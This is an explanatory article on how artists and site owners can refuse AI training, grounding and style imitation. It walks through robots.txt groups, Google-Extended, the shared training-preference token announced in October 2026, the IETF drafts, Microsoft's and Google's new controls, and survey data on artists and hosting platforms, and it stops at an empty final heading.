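# AI training opt-outs and refusals to imitate named people: do they respect creators' consent?

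## How a published work reaches an AI model, and where its maker can refuse

Generative AI models produce text, images, music or speech on request. Developers train them on enormous collections of existing works, which they or others have copied from public web pages, mostly without asking the people who made them. A creator (anyone who makes works or performs, such as a writer, photographer or actor) has three main ways to refuse. She can publish a notice that AI developers should not use her work for training. She can enter her works, or her own name and face, in a registry, a central list of what developers should leave alone. Or she can rely on a model's developer to make it decline when a user asks for an imitation of her by name. Most of these arrangements are opt-outs, which let developers use a work unless someone refuses, whereas an opt-in requires them to get agreement first.

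Each kind of refusal takes effect at a different point between the work and the model. Suppose an illustrator draws a heron and posts it on her own website, which she built with the hosting service Squarespace, and on ArtStation, where professional artists show their portfolios. Because she drew it for herself, she is the rightholder, the person or company that owns the legal rights in a work. If she had drawn it under contract for a publisher, the publisher might hold the rights, and the choice to refuse might not be hers.

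### From the drawing to the training set

The illustrator decides what to show and where, but each site's operator decides what notice, if any, machines receive. The usual notice is robots.txt, a text file listing the paths that named crawlers may fetch. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, and its operator is free to ignore the file. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) examined 1,182 artists' websites, about a fifth of them on Squarespace and another fifth on ArtStation. Squarespace offered a button that disallows AI crawlers in robots.txt, and 17% of its artists had used it. ArtStation's artists could not edit the file, which did not disallow any AI crawlers, although the platform did give automated visitors captcha-style tests. So the illustrator can refuse AI crawlers herself if she posts the heron on Squarespace, but on ArtStation she depends on the platform. She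 could also attach a strict licence, but Hollich, in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, guidance from the nonprofit behind the Creative Commons licences, advises that the stricter versions of those licences do little to prevent AI use.

Then other people copy the picture. A fan pins it to a board, a blog reposts it, and a shop prints it on a mug and posts a photo of the mug. Each copy has its own address on a site someone else runs, so the illustrator's robots.txt doesn't apply to it. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, a position paper from Sony AI, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) consider it unachievable for a rightholder to opt out everywhere a work appears.

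Some marks do travel with the file, such as a watermark or the copyright field in an image's hidden data. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, searched for them in CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images assembled for training. In a subset of 4.8 million images with English captions, 2.3% had the copyright field filled in and 0.2% had a copyright notice in the caption. The researchers also checked 955 random images by eye and found watermarks on 106. The most accurate of the four software detectors they tried caught 59% of the watermarked images, and about half of the images it flagged had no watermark. A curator who relied on it to exclude watermarked work would therefore miss about four in ten such images. A watermark also may not count as a refusal, since it claims ownership without mentioning training.

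The next step is crawling. Well-behaved crawlers identify themselves to sites by a name called a user agent. GPTBot collects training material for OpenAI, and CCBot collects pages for Common Crawl, a web archive that many AI developers draw data from. The crawler's operator decides whether to follow robots.txt. The operator of the site's server can also refuse to send the page, which works without the crawler's cooperation, but only if the server recognises the crawler.

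Dataset curators then draw on the archive. CommonPool's curators took image tags from Common Crawl's pages and kept the image address and caption from each. They downloaded the images to filter them, but released only the list of addresses and captions. Anyone training a model on CommonPool has to download the images again from the sites that host them.

The list omits the address of the page where the illustrator's picture appeared, so a user of the dataset cannot look up the terms she wrote there. The file may sit on a delivery network whose terms are unrelated to hers. Lee and colleagues also point out that the usual download does not give the name of any AI crawler, so a robots.txt rule against GPTBot does not apply to it. She can still take the file down or move it. In a sample of 12.8 million CommonPool entries, about 23% of the links no longer yielded an image. But removing the file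 also takes the heron away from human visitors at that address, and it does not affect the fan's copy or downloads that have already happened.

During training, software repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until its output comes close to the examples. The developer alone chooses those examples and could check each source for new refusals just before training starts, but creators can seldom find out whether it did. The trained model contains no separate file for each work that could be deleted, even if it can reproduce some of its examples closely. Hutiri and colleagues therefore regard an opt-out as ineffective after training. They add that developers can train later models on pictures generated by the earlier one, after which nobody can trace the original works.

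### Live answers and lookalikes

A model can still fetch the illustrator's page after training. Suppose a user asks a chatbot which artists draw wading birds. According to Google, the model first determines whether a web search could improve its answer. If so, it generates queries, runs them, and uses the results to write a response, which it returns with its sources. This process, called grounding, fetches pages to answer one person's question rather than to train the model.

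The company behind the chatbot decides when to fetch a page, and the site's operator may be able to refuse. A site can use robots.txt to block OAI-SearchBot, the crawler OpenAI runs for ChatGPT's search results. Another agent, ChatGPT-User, visits pages when a user's question calls for it, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to those visits because a person started them. In June 2026, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a switch that removes a site from the AI-written answers in Google's search engine, and Google began testing it with some British site owners. Control over single pages is due on 3 March 2027, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. The switch is in the site manager's account, so the illustrator would again depend on ArtStation for her page there.

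Makers can change their minds most easily at the retrieval stage. OpenAI's search takes about 24 hours to adjust to a new robots.txt, and Google's switch generally needs a few days to take effect.

The last stage is output that looks like her work. A user types her name and asks for a heron in her style. An output filter is software that checks the request or the finished picture and stops it if it matches something the developer has chosen to block. When a model or product declines to produce a named person's style, voice or likeness, this is called an imitation refusal. The developer writes the list of names, and an artist can at most ask to be added. Copyright gives her little leverage because it does not normally cover style. Hutiri and colleagues cite the early 2025 fashion for generating pictures in the style of a well-known animation studio.

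A model can produce something that resembles her work without having trained on her original. Reposted copies or other people's imitations in the training set may be enough, and a user can upload the heron along with the request. She also cannot easily prove a connection, since, as Hollich notes, individual works generally cannot be traced reliably to particular AI responses. Hutiri and colleagues would replace the blanket filter with a check on each request. The system would refuse unless the rightholder had agreed to that kind of use, so a musician could, for example, permit private use and forbid advertising. This scheme is more flexible, but the developer would still have to run the check honestly.

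### Three things to refuse

The illustrator may object to any of three uses of her work, and the controls for them are largely separate.

| What she refuses | Example of a control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copying for training | A robots.txt rule against GPTBot | Live answers, imitation, models already trained |
| Retrieval or quotation in live answers | A rule against OAI-SearchBot, or Google's search switch | Training, imitation |
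| Imitation of her style, voice or likeness | An imitation refusal for her name | Training on her pictures, live answers about her |

OpenAI treats its robots.txt settings as independent of one another, so a site can stay in ChatGPT's search results while refusing training. Google's *Search generative AI control* does not affect AI training, according to its help page. To control training, Google directs site owners to Google-Extended, a policy token (a name in robots.txt that stands for a use of content rather than a crawler).

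A site that uses the Google-Extended token refuses both training and grounding for Gemini, Google's AI model, and for Vertex AI, its service for businesses, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation*. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that a newer token, which the four companies agreed to support in October 2026, will also keep a site out of both training and Gemini's grounded answers at Google. An illustrator who wants Gemini to recommend her to clients but not to learn from her drawings cannot tell Google so with either token.

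Her wish is common. According to *aipref update*, a participant's account of work on AI preference signals for websites, sites most often ask for a way to stay findable through search while refusing training and other automated processing. Other creators want less exposure. Many of the queer artists who took part in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) did not want their art in training data at all, although earlier critics had treated the absence of queer people from such data as a harm.

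### Consent, and following the rule

In medicine, research and data protection, agreement ordinarily counts as consent only if it is informed, free, specific and revocable. The person must know what will happen and who will do it, be able to refuse without a penalty that leaves no real choice, agree to a stated use, and be able to withdraw later. The main dispute over opt-outs is whether silence can ever meet this standard.

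The heron's path makes it hard for consent to be informed, free, specific or possible to withdraw. In the survey for *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, 59% of 203 artists had never heard of robots.txt, so they could not use it to make an informed choice. Whether the choice is free is harder to judge. A site that leaves Google's AI answers gives up all visits from features that reach billions of users, though The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results* argues that hardly anyone clicks those source links anyway. Consent is least specific at training, where Hutiri and colleagues see a single yes or no to every future use of a model. Withdrawal takes effect within days for live answers but hardly works at all for a trained model.

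A company can follow every applicable rule and still lack the maker's consent, because the rules apply only to particular programs at particular times. Suppose that CCBot fetches the illustrator's page in March, when her robots.txt doesn't mention it. In May she reads about AI training and blocks CCBot, which then stays away. A year later a developer downloads the heron through a link that a dataset took from the March archive. CCBot followed the rules, but the developer took the picture after she had refused. Lee and colleagues found signs that this happens often. In a sample from CommonPool's 50 most common domains, 353,324 images came from addresses whose robots.txt named CCBot, and for 89% of those images the file banned it entirely. Since Common Crawl respects robots.txt, the researchers suspect that the owners added the bans after Common Crawl had collected their pages.

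A signal can also block access that a creator would have allowed. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) uses the term delegated consent for a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users. A crawler that obeys such a signal respects the platform's decision, but no one asks the shop owner or artist who would have liked the exposure.

Part of the disagreement is over what consent means. Lee and colleagues say consent is obtained when someone gets the data in the way its host or owner proposes, a test of conduct that an outsider can apply. Lawenda's benchmark is the rightholder's informed choice, which is closer to the ordinary standard, but an outsider cannot tell from a file on a server whether the rightholder made such a choice.

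### Six questions for any protection

A notice, a registry and an output filter have little in common technically, but the illustrator can ask the same questions about each.

1. Could she refuse before the use? A control that appeared in 2026 does nothing about a model that finished training in 2024.
2. Did she make the choice herself, or did a platform, an employer or a default setting make it for her?
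3. Does the refusal follow the work to its copies? A rule for her own site stops at the edge of that site. A registry that recognised the picture itself could in principle reach further.
4. Do the recipients obey? Most of these signals are requests, so this is a matter for measurement, one company and one crawler at a time.
5. Can anyone check? Server logs show her whether a crawler fetched a page that robots.txt had closed to it. Signals about use are harder to police, because the breach happens inside a company after a perfectly permissible visit, and *aipref update* concedes that site operators have no obvious way of checking them.
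6. Is there a remedy, such as deletion, payment or a court order, and can a person of ordinary means get it?

The fifth question probably matters more than its place in the list suggests. If she cannot find out what a developer did with the heron, she has to trust that the developer respected her refusal, and a legal remedy is of little use if she cannot show that anything went wrong.

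## Writing a refusal that crawlers can read

Most written refusals sit in robots.txt, formally called the Robots Exclusion Protocol (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining robots.txt*). Website owners had followed it informally since 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it formally as RFC 9309 in September 2022. The format is simple, but whether a refusal has any effect depends on small details.

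### How a crawler reads the file

A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each group opens with one or more `User-agent` lines, which name the crawlers it addresses, and continues with `Allow` and `Disallow` lines, each followed by a path on the site. Suppose the illustrator's file looks like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /sketchbook/
Allow: /sketchbook/herons/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

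A crawler first looks for a group with its own name. GPTBot finds one, follows it and ignores the other group. The single slash matches every address on the site, so GPTBot should fetch nothing. Bingbot, Microsoft's search crawler, isn't named, so it follows the group marked with an asterisk, which applies to every crawler without its own group.

Bingbot then compares each address with the rules in that group and applies the one with the longest matching path. A picture at `/sketchbook/owl.jpg` matches only the `Disallow` line, so Bingbot doesn't fetch it. A picture at `/sketchbook/herons/grey.jpg` matches both lines, but the `Allow` line has the longer path, so Bingbot may fetch it. If no rule matches, as with `/shop/`, Bingbot may fetch the page. The order of the lines makes no difference, and if an `Allow` and a `Disallow` have the same path, the `Allow` applies.

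A named group replaces the wildcard group instead of adding to it, which people often get wrong. If the illustrator had given GPTBot its own group that disallowed only `/shop/`, GPTBot could have fetched the entire sketchbook, which she had disallowed only in the wildcard group.

*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025) explains that a crawler may keep its copy of the file for up to 24 hours, so a new rule can take a day to reach the crawler. The file applies only to the address it is served from. If the illustrator's host serves her pictures from a separate delivery address, crawlers check the file at that address instead, which she probably cannot edit.

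RFC 9309 also covers only crawling, not how content is used after a crawler has fetched it. Gary Illyes of Google made this point in a video that *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reported on 22 October 2026. A rule against GPTBot therefore works as a refusal of training only because OpenAI collects training material with that crawler.

### The older signals

The oldest method is to list the crawlers that collect for training: GPTBot for OpenAI, ClaudeBot for Anthropic and CCBot for Common Crawl. A crawler that complies never takes the page, so the developer has nothing to misuse. But the site's owner must keep the list current, because a crawler that a company launches next month falls under the wildcard group until the owner hears of it and adds its name. Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, a blog post for companies that buy web data, adds that data vendors could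 point to the gaps on sites that stopped updating their lists. Blocking CCBot also keeps a page out of an archive that people use for many purposes besides AI.

Google-Extended is a policy token that controls only what Google may do with a page after fetching it, so Googlebot can still fetch the page for search. 9to5Google's *Google lets sites control whether they are used for Bard* (2023) describes its launch in September 2023. Google had called for a modern successor to robots.txt that July and, because there wasn't one yet, offered this token for its own products. At launch it applied to training for Bard (now Gemini) and Vertex AI. It now also covers grounding.

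In late 2022 the art-sharing site DeviantArt introduced two tags, `noai` and `noimageai`, which a site can place in a page's hidden code or have its server send in a header with the file. The header has an advantage for pictures because dataset builders usually download them without opening the page. A common downloader, img2dataset, skips images with these headers by default, but its user can switch that off. The tags never became a formal standard.

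A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, another standards body, developed the TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep. TDM stands for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, which EU copyright law permits unless the rightholder reserves their rights. A site makes that reservation by setting `tdm-reservation` to 1 in a file at a fixed address, in a server header, or in the page's code. It can also link to a policy that explains how to get a licence. TDMRep suits publishers with a licensing department better than it suits a single illustrator, who may have nothing to put in the policy.

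Spawning, a company that builds opt-out tools for artists, launched ai.txt in 2023. It resembles robots.txt but sets permissions by file type, so a photographer could refuse the use of images and allow the use of text. Spawning intended developers to check the file when they download a work for training, not when a crawler first finds the page. The check would catch a ban added after the crawler's visit, as the illustrator's was, but only if the developer runs it.

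Cloudflare, whose servers sit between many websites and their visitors, created Content Signals in 2025. A site adds a `Content-Signal` line to robots.txt with up to three entries, such as `search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no`. *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals* (Tremante and Romm, 2025) defines `ai-train` as covering training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and `ai-input` as covering grounding and other live use of content in AI answers. This is close to what most sites want, since a site can say "list me in search, don't train on me, don't summarise me" in one line.

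Really Simple Licensing, also from 2025, adds a `License` line to robots.txt that points to a file of terms. The terms can include a price, such as a fee for each crawl or for each AI answer that uses the page. Really Simple Licensing is the only signal in this group designed mainly for selling permission, and it works only if a buyer reads it.

The last two share a technical weakness. Google's parser drops any line in robots.txt it does not recognise, according to *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026). A new kind of line therefore has no effect on a company until that company updates its software to look for it.

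### The shared token of 30 October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour one robots.txt instruction against AI training. On the same afternoon Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, wrote to an IETF mailing list that he had submitted the specification and that Anthropic had started to build support for it. The specification is a ten-page Internet-Draft, the IETF's form for proposals. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, avoids the problem of unrecognised lines by adding no new kind of line at all. The site's owner writes an ordinary group, but puts a policy token where a crawler's name would stand:

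```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This group, Kelley's own example, refuses training on the whole site except the press kit. The rule with the longest matching path applies, as it does for crawling. Older software that doesn't recognize the token treats it as the name of an unfamiliar crawler and skips the group. The token starts with a double underscore because some parsers match names loosely, and Kessler explains that this prefix makes an accidental match unlikely.

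Site owners normally use `Disallow` to ask crawlers to stay away from a page. Under this token, they use the same syntax to ask developers not to train on the page, and crawlers may still fetch it. Developers may choose not to fetch such pages, but the draft does not include that request. An owner who wants fewer visits from AI crawlers still has to block them by name or at the server.

The token does have the advantage of applying to a use of the page, whichever program fetched it, whereas a rule against GPTBot applies only to GPTBot. In principle, the token should also keep a company that fetched the heron for its search index from later training on that index.

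Under Kelley's rule, the wildcard group does not apply to the `__usage_ai-training` token. If a robots.txt file has no group for that token, the rule treats its owner as having expressed no preference about training, even if the file closes the entire site to every crawler. Kelley pointed out on the mailing list that, by this standard, no robots.txt file published up to that day expressed a preference. The rule makes some sense, because many owners wrote their wildcard groups years ago to save bandwidth or hide unfinished pages, without thinking of AI. But an owner who wrote `User-agent: *` and `Disallow: /` specifically to keep AI companies out now has to add a group for the token.

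**What counts as training.** The token takes its definition from a draft vocabulary under discussion at the IETF. Under that definition, a developer trains on a digital file when it uses the file to change the learned numbers, or parameters, of a generative model. Fetching the heron picture to answer a question therefore doesn't count, and neither does using it to train a system that only sorts or ranks pictures.

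OpenAI's wording may be narrower than the IETF's. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises to honour preferences about "foundational generative AI training" but does not define "foundational". If it means the initial training of large general models, the promise could exclude later fine-tuning on a smaller set of drawings, which the IETF wording clearly covers. OpenAI has said it will publish details when it implements the signal.

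**Start dates.** The announcements came on one day, but the companies have set different timetables.

- Microsoft will honour the token from 1 February 2027, as it crawls.
- Google aims for early 2027.
- OpenAI has promised support "in the coming months".
- Anthropic has started work and has given no date for finishing it.

No company has announced complete support since then. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, wrote on 10 November that Anthropic was rolling out support. Phillips (2026), in *One Signal, Three Decisions*, described the same position on 28 November and reported that nothing was yet live across all four. Both accounts go slightly further than Kelley's own message, which said only that implementation had started. Google's changelog for its crawler documentation records the 30 October notice as an intention to support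 the signal. As of December 2026, a site should therefore add the token but rely on its older rules.

Meta has not joined. A spokesman wrote that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences, without committing it to this one.

### Google's reading of the token

If a site refuses training with the shared token and does not mention Google-Extended, Google plans to treat the site as if it had disallowed Google-Extended too. This will remove the site from Gemini's grounded answers.

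John Mueller, who speaks for Google to website owners, presents this arrangement as flexible in a post that Schwartz (2026) quotes in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*. Owners can state a broad choice with the shared token and then adjust it for one company with that company's own control. Sites that specifically allow Google-Extended remain eligible to appear in Gemini's answers and receive clicks from them.

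Several commentators advise adding an explicit `Allow` for Google-Extended to keep Gemini's grounding. They mostly leave out that this also appears to let Google train on the site, which the owner wanted to refuse. Google treats the explicit rule as the more specific one, and Google-Extended controls both grounding and training.

None of this touches Google Search itself. Google-Extended affects neither a site's inclusion in search results nor its ranking.

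### Microsoft's new preferences, and the end of two old ones

Microsoft, by contrast, separated the two uses. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company as promising that owners can make choices about "training, grounding, or both" without losing eligibility for Bing's search results. The shared token controls training. For grounding, owners set one of three values on each page. `Allow` is the default, `Disallow` refuses grounding, and `DisallowExtended` lets Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, use the page but withholds it from the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses. Owners can also set a training preference on a single page, where it overrides robots.txt.

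At the same time, Microsoft is retiring the controls it has offered since 2023. These are two page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, which older search engines used to decide whether to show a stored copy of a page. Microsoft also used NoArchive to keep a page out of its chatbot's answers and out of training, and NoCache to limit both uses to the page's address, title and snippet.

| Date | What changes at Microsoft |
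|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Sites that still use NoArchive or NoCache can record a temporary grounding preference in Bing Webmaster Tools, Microsoft's account for site owners |
| 1 February 2027 | Microsoft starts to honour the new training and grounding preferences |
| 1 March 2027 | NoArchive and NoCache stop working as AI controls |

Abu-Fadel gives 1 February for the retirement, but the more detailed accounts by Rijo, Sasson and Phillips all give 1 March.

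Owners who do nothing lose their protection because pages without a new preference allow grounding by default, and owners who make only some of the changes may lose it sooner. Sasson reports from Microsoft's announcement that once Microsoft detects either new preference on a site, including the shared token, it ignores all remaining NoArchive and NoCache tags there. A photographer who has relied on NoArchive to stay out of Copilot could therefore open all her pages to grounding if she adds the token to robots.txt after reading advice in the news to do so. She can avoid this by setting the new grounding preference on every page before adding the token.

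### The two drafts at the IETF

The shared token appeared during a slower effort to write a standard. The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) in early 2025, and the group has adopted two drafts, meaning that its members roughly agree to pursue those approaches. Kelley's draft has no such backing. It is one of more than 1,000 individual submissions the IETF receives each year, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) by Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a university centre for technology policy.

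*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), one of the adopted drafts, supplies the terms for a refusal. Its September version defines three kinds of use but still carries a warning that the group has not agreed on the text.

| Category | Label | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Training | `train-ai` | Changing the learned parameters of a generative model |
| AI Use | `ai-use` | Feeding the work to a generative model, unless the user supplied it directly |
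| Search | `search` | Selecting works and directing people to them, with a link to the original |

AI Use is the newest category and the least settled. The August version by Keller and Thomson contained only training and search. AI Use would cover grounding, but it would not cover a fan who uploads the heron and asks for a variation. The group has not yet decided what happens when a user only pastes in a link.

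Permission for search partly overrides a refusal of training. The search category excludes summaries, but a search engine may still train models on the work as long as those models serve only the search function. An owner who sets `train-ai=n, search=y` has therefore agreed to some machine learning on her pictures.

An artist may not control every signal on her work, since a platform can state its own preference alongside the one she attaches to a picture. When statements conflict, the most restrictive applies, so a refusal by either the artist or the platform would override the other's permission. Private agreements generally override all such statements. If nobody has stated a preference, it is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson leave each developer to decide what to do.

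The other adopted draft, by Illyes and Thomson, deals with attaching those words to a work. It offers a new line for robots.txt and a header of the same name that a server can send with each file:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

Here the `Allow` and `Disallow` lines govern fetching, and the `Content-Usage` line governs use after fetching. This is tidier than Kelley's method, in which the meaning of `Allow` and `Disallow` depends on the name above them, and it can cover all three categories. The line also works in a wildcard group, where it applies to every crawler that doesn't have its own group. The `Content-Usage` labels are similar to Cloudflare's but not identical (`train-ai=n` against `ai-train=no`), so a program written to read one set will not recognize the other.

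Under this draft, a crawler follows the preference in the robots.txt that was current when it fetched the page. Later changes do not affect pages already fetched. No preference applies to paths that crawlers are not allowed to fetch.

The token's advantage over `Content-Usage` is that crawlers could start reading it sooner. Cooper grants that many existing crawlers could do so almost immediately, because they already support its syntax.

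### The dispute over what the token leaves out

The companies mainly argue that the token is convenient. Until now, site owners had to find the name of every AI crawler and write a rule for each, and one group now replaces that growing list. Google adds that site owners can benefit from the IETF's definition of training while the other terms are still being debated, and that the proposal responds to requests from publishers, civil society groups and regulators. It also says the token is consistent with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which recognises robots.txt as a primary way for publishers to state machine-readable preferences. All four companies are keeping their existing controls, so only users of Microsoft's two old tags lose a rule that works today.

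Cooper does not dispute that a training preference is useful, but she objects that it came without any others. Google and Microsoft, which together hold almost the entire web search market, both signed up, yet neither used the occasion to let sites declare "search: yes; AI training: no" in the same simple way. Meanwhile, the industry's attention has moved from training to how models use pages when they answer questions.

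Google's reply that the token delivers what the IETF has already settled holds for grounding, where the definitions are still disputed. It is weaker for search, because the working group had provisionally agreed most of that definition by the autumn. A site can already allow search by letting Googlebot in, but it cannot tell both Google and Microsoft in one shared line that it accepts links and refuses summaries. For an illustrator who depends on visits to her website, refusing summaries may be more valuable than refusing training. Abu-Fadel, drawing on an explainer in the trade publication Digiday, notes that live retrieval has become an important part of some licensing deals between publishers and AI companies, which gives the companies a commercial reason to settle training first.

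Alex Springer, technical lead of the publishers' standards coalition SPUR, criticizes four companies for backing a draft before the IETF had reviewed it, which he calls "the antithesis" of the standards process. He also objects that the draft, as he reads it, permits training wherever an owner has not refused. Strictly, the token's absence expresses no preference either way, but Springer is right about the effect, because a developer who trains on everything without a refusal treats that absence as permission.

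Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for independent websites, points out that the companies have not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using sources such as Common Crawl. A developer could obey the token when its own crawler visits a page and still get the same page from someone who didn't. Bannister calls the token "window dressing", though he thinks it is worth adding as one of many controls. His objection seems to me the most serious for creators because pictures mostly reach training sets through intermediaries, as the heron example showed.

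The draft also provides no way to check compliance, and no payment.

### Google's switch for AI search

None of these tokens covers Google's AI-written search answers. Google builds its AI Overviews and AI Mode from pages that Googlebot has fetched for search, so blocking Google-Extended does not keep a site out of them, and blocking Googlebot would remove the site from search. Site owners could already restrict what Google quotes with snippet settings such as `nosnippet`, but these also shorten or remove the description under an ordinary search result.

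The Search generative AI control, a switch Google announced in June 2026, applies to AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI Overviews in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. According to the announcement, quoted by OSnews, Google does not use a site's choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in search. Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results* reports that Google planned a worldwide release after the British test. PPC Land traces the control to the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, which had imposed a binding requirement on Google by June.

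An owner sets the control in Search Console, Google's account for site owners, and it applies to a whole property, meaning a site or a section registered there. A section can follow its parent's setting or have its own, so an artist could keep her shop in AI answers and take her portfolio out. The choice is stored in a Google account, so no other company can read it and no outsider can see whether a site has made it. In June, Southern (2026) objected in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* that Google had not yet given owners the click data they would need to judge what they would lose by leaving.

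### A file for the illustrator

Suppose the illustrator moves her site to a host that lets her edit robots.txt. She wants people to find her through search engines and does not want anyone to train on her drawings. In December 2026 she could write:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: Meta-ExternalAgent
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

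User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The first group allows every crawler she has not named, including Googlebot, Bingbot and OAI-SearchBot. The second blocks crawlers that collect training data and sets Google's own token. The third adds the shared preference.

| Company | How it reads the file today | How it reads the file once it supports the token |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot stays away; ChatGPT's search may list her | The same, with training now refused twice |
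| Anthropic | ClaudeBot stays away; its search crawler may visit | The same, with training now refused twice |
| Google | Listed in Search and open to AI Overviews; no Gemini training or grounding | No change, because she has named Google-Extended |
| Microsoft | Listed in Bing; no refusal of training that it recognises | Training refused; listing and grounding still allowed |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent stays away; other Meta crawlers may visit | No commitment to support it |

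The token changes the result only at Microsoft, which has never offered a robots.txt rule against training alone. Until 1 February she would have to put NoArchive or NoCache on her pages to refuse training there, and then deal with the switchover described above. She may reasonably decide this isn't worth the trouble for one site over two months.

If she kept only the last group, which is much shorter, her file would refuse almost nothing today. By spring 2027, if the companies keep to their timetables, it would refuse training by the four that signed up and, at Google, grounding for Gemini as well. It would not affect CCBot or Meta's crawler, and GPTBot and ClaudeBot could still fetch her pages. She still needs the long list to refuse companies outside the agreement.

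Sasson found nothing in OpenAI's documents on whether a GPTBot rule or the shared token prevails if one allows and the other refuses, so the outcome is uncertain. Her file avoids the question because the two agree, which is a good reason to update them together.

She would also need the switch in Search Console to keep the heron out of Google's AI Overviews, and Microsoft's grounding preference on each page to keep it out of Copilot. If she sells prints through a business account with Meta, a contract may override part of the file. Technical SEO News, the site that published Sasson's account, reports that Meta's commercial terms from 30 October give it the right to crawl the sites of businesses that use its products and to train AI on them.

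## Who sets the refusal, and whose work it covers

The illustrator's robots.txt covers only her own site, but another site's robots.txt can cover her work. Suppose the shop that prints her heron drawing on mugs refuses AI training for its whole site. The refusal covers her drawing too, even though the shop made it without considering her. If the shop later allows AI crawlers, they can collect her drawing as well.

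In *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, a policy brief from the think tank Open Future, Keller (2026) points out that the site owners who control access to pages often don't hold the rights to the work on them. Law student Barbara Rasin (2025), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, distinguishes location-based opt-outs, which attach to a web address, from unit-based ones, which attach to the work itself. Unit-based opt-outs usually depend on metadata (descriptive data stored inside a file), which is easy to lose. For example, the social network X strips some metadata from pictures when users upload them.

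Newton-Rex (2024), in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, uses his own music as an example. He is a composer and a former executive at Stability AI, which makes image and music generators. His recordings are on MySpace, Bebo, SoundCloud, Spotify, his own website and elsewhere. Two companies publish his sheet music, and he assumes there are copies he has forgotten.

A site's owner can also withdraw a refusal. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* found that 484 popular sites removed their rules against GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Stack Exchange. When the publisher owns the copyright, the decision is the rightholder's. But removing the rule also lets GPTBot crawl pictures by a freelance photographer who kept her copyright, and the robots.txt file doesn't show whether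 anyone asked her.

Sometimes a crawling ban stays in place though nobody currently in charge wants it. *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, a message to an IETF mailing list, describes a ban on crawling some public-domain material at the Library of Congress. The ban was not the library's policy, but a deputy librarian could not get it removed. Another objection in the message is that robots.txt gives "inappropriate power for the platforms" on sites that host many people's pages.

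### What hosting platforms let artists change

For *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, researchers opened accounts with the eight hosting services most common among 1,182 artists and looked for a way to refuse AI crawlers. They had found the artists through the member lists of two American artists' associations.

| Service | Share of artists' sites | Could the artist refuse AI crawlers in robots.txt? | Sites refusing |
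|---|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | 20.7% | Yes, with one button | 17% |
| ArtStation | 20.4% | No | 0% |
| Wix, paid | 9.3% | Yes, by editing the file | 0% |
| Adobe Portfolio | 4.8% | No, only search engines | 0% |
| Wix, free | 3.5% | No | 0% |
| Weebly | 3.1% | No, only search engines | 0% |
| Shopify | 1.7% | No | 0% |
| Carbonmade | 1.5% | No, but the service refuses for everyone | 100% |

On six of the eight services, artists could not control what robots.txt told AI crawlers. Carbonmade refused GPTBot and CCBot for all its artists. Paid Wix accounts gave artists the most control, but nobody had used it, perhaps because the interface was confusing, as the researchers themselves found. Squarespace told its customers "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", but its opt-out button only added ten crawler names to robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore.

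The platform may also want the work for its own use. Adobe and ArtStation stated in their terms that they would not use or license customers' work for generative AI. Wix's terms allowed it to train its own AI tools on customers' content to maintain and improve its services.

In the accompanying survey of 203 artists, two thirds of whom called themselves professionals, more than 97% wanted a way to keep AI crawlers off their sites. Of the 119 who had never heard of robots.txt, 113 understood it after a short explanation, and 75% of the group then said they were likely to use it. But of the 38 artists who had a personal website and already knew of robots.txt, 27 had never used it, most often because they did not know how. Nine of the 38 had no control over the file.

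The researchers compare the 75% who said they would refuse with the 17% who had pressed Squarespace's button, and suspect that ignorance and poor design explain the gap. This is plausible, but the two figures come from different people, and agreeing to something in a survey takes little effort. The sample also probably dislikes AI more than artists in general do, because the researchers recruited through artists' own networks, and most respondents who had taken action against AI used Glaze, a tool that alters pictures to disrupt imitation of their style. The survey better supports a narrower claim, that many artists who want to refuse do not know how or cannot.

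### Counting refusals since 2023

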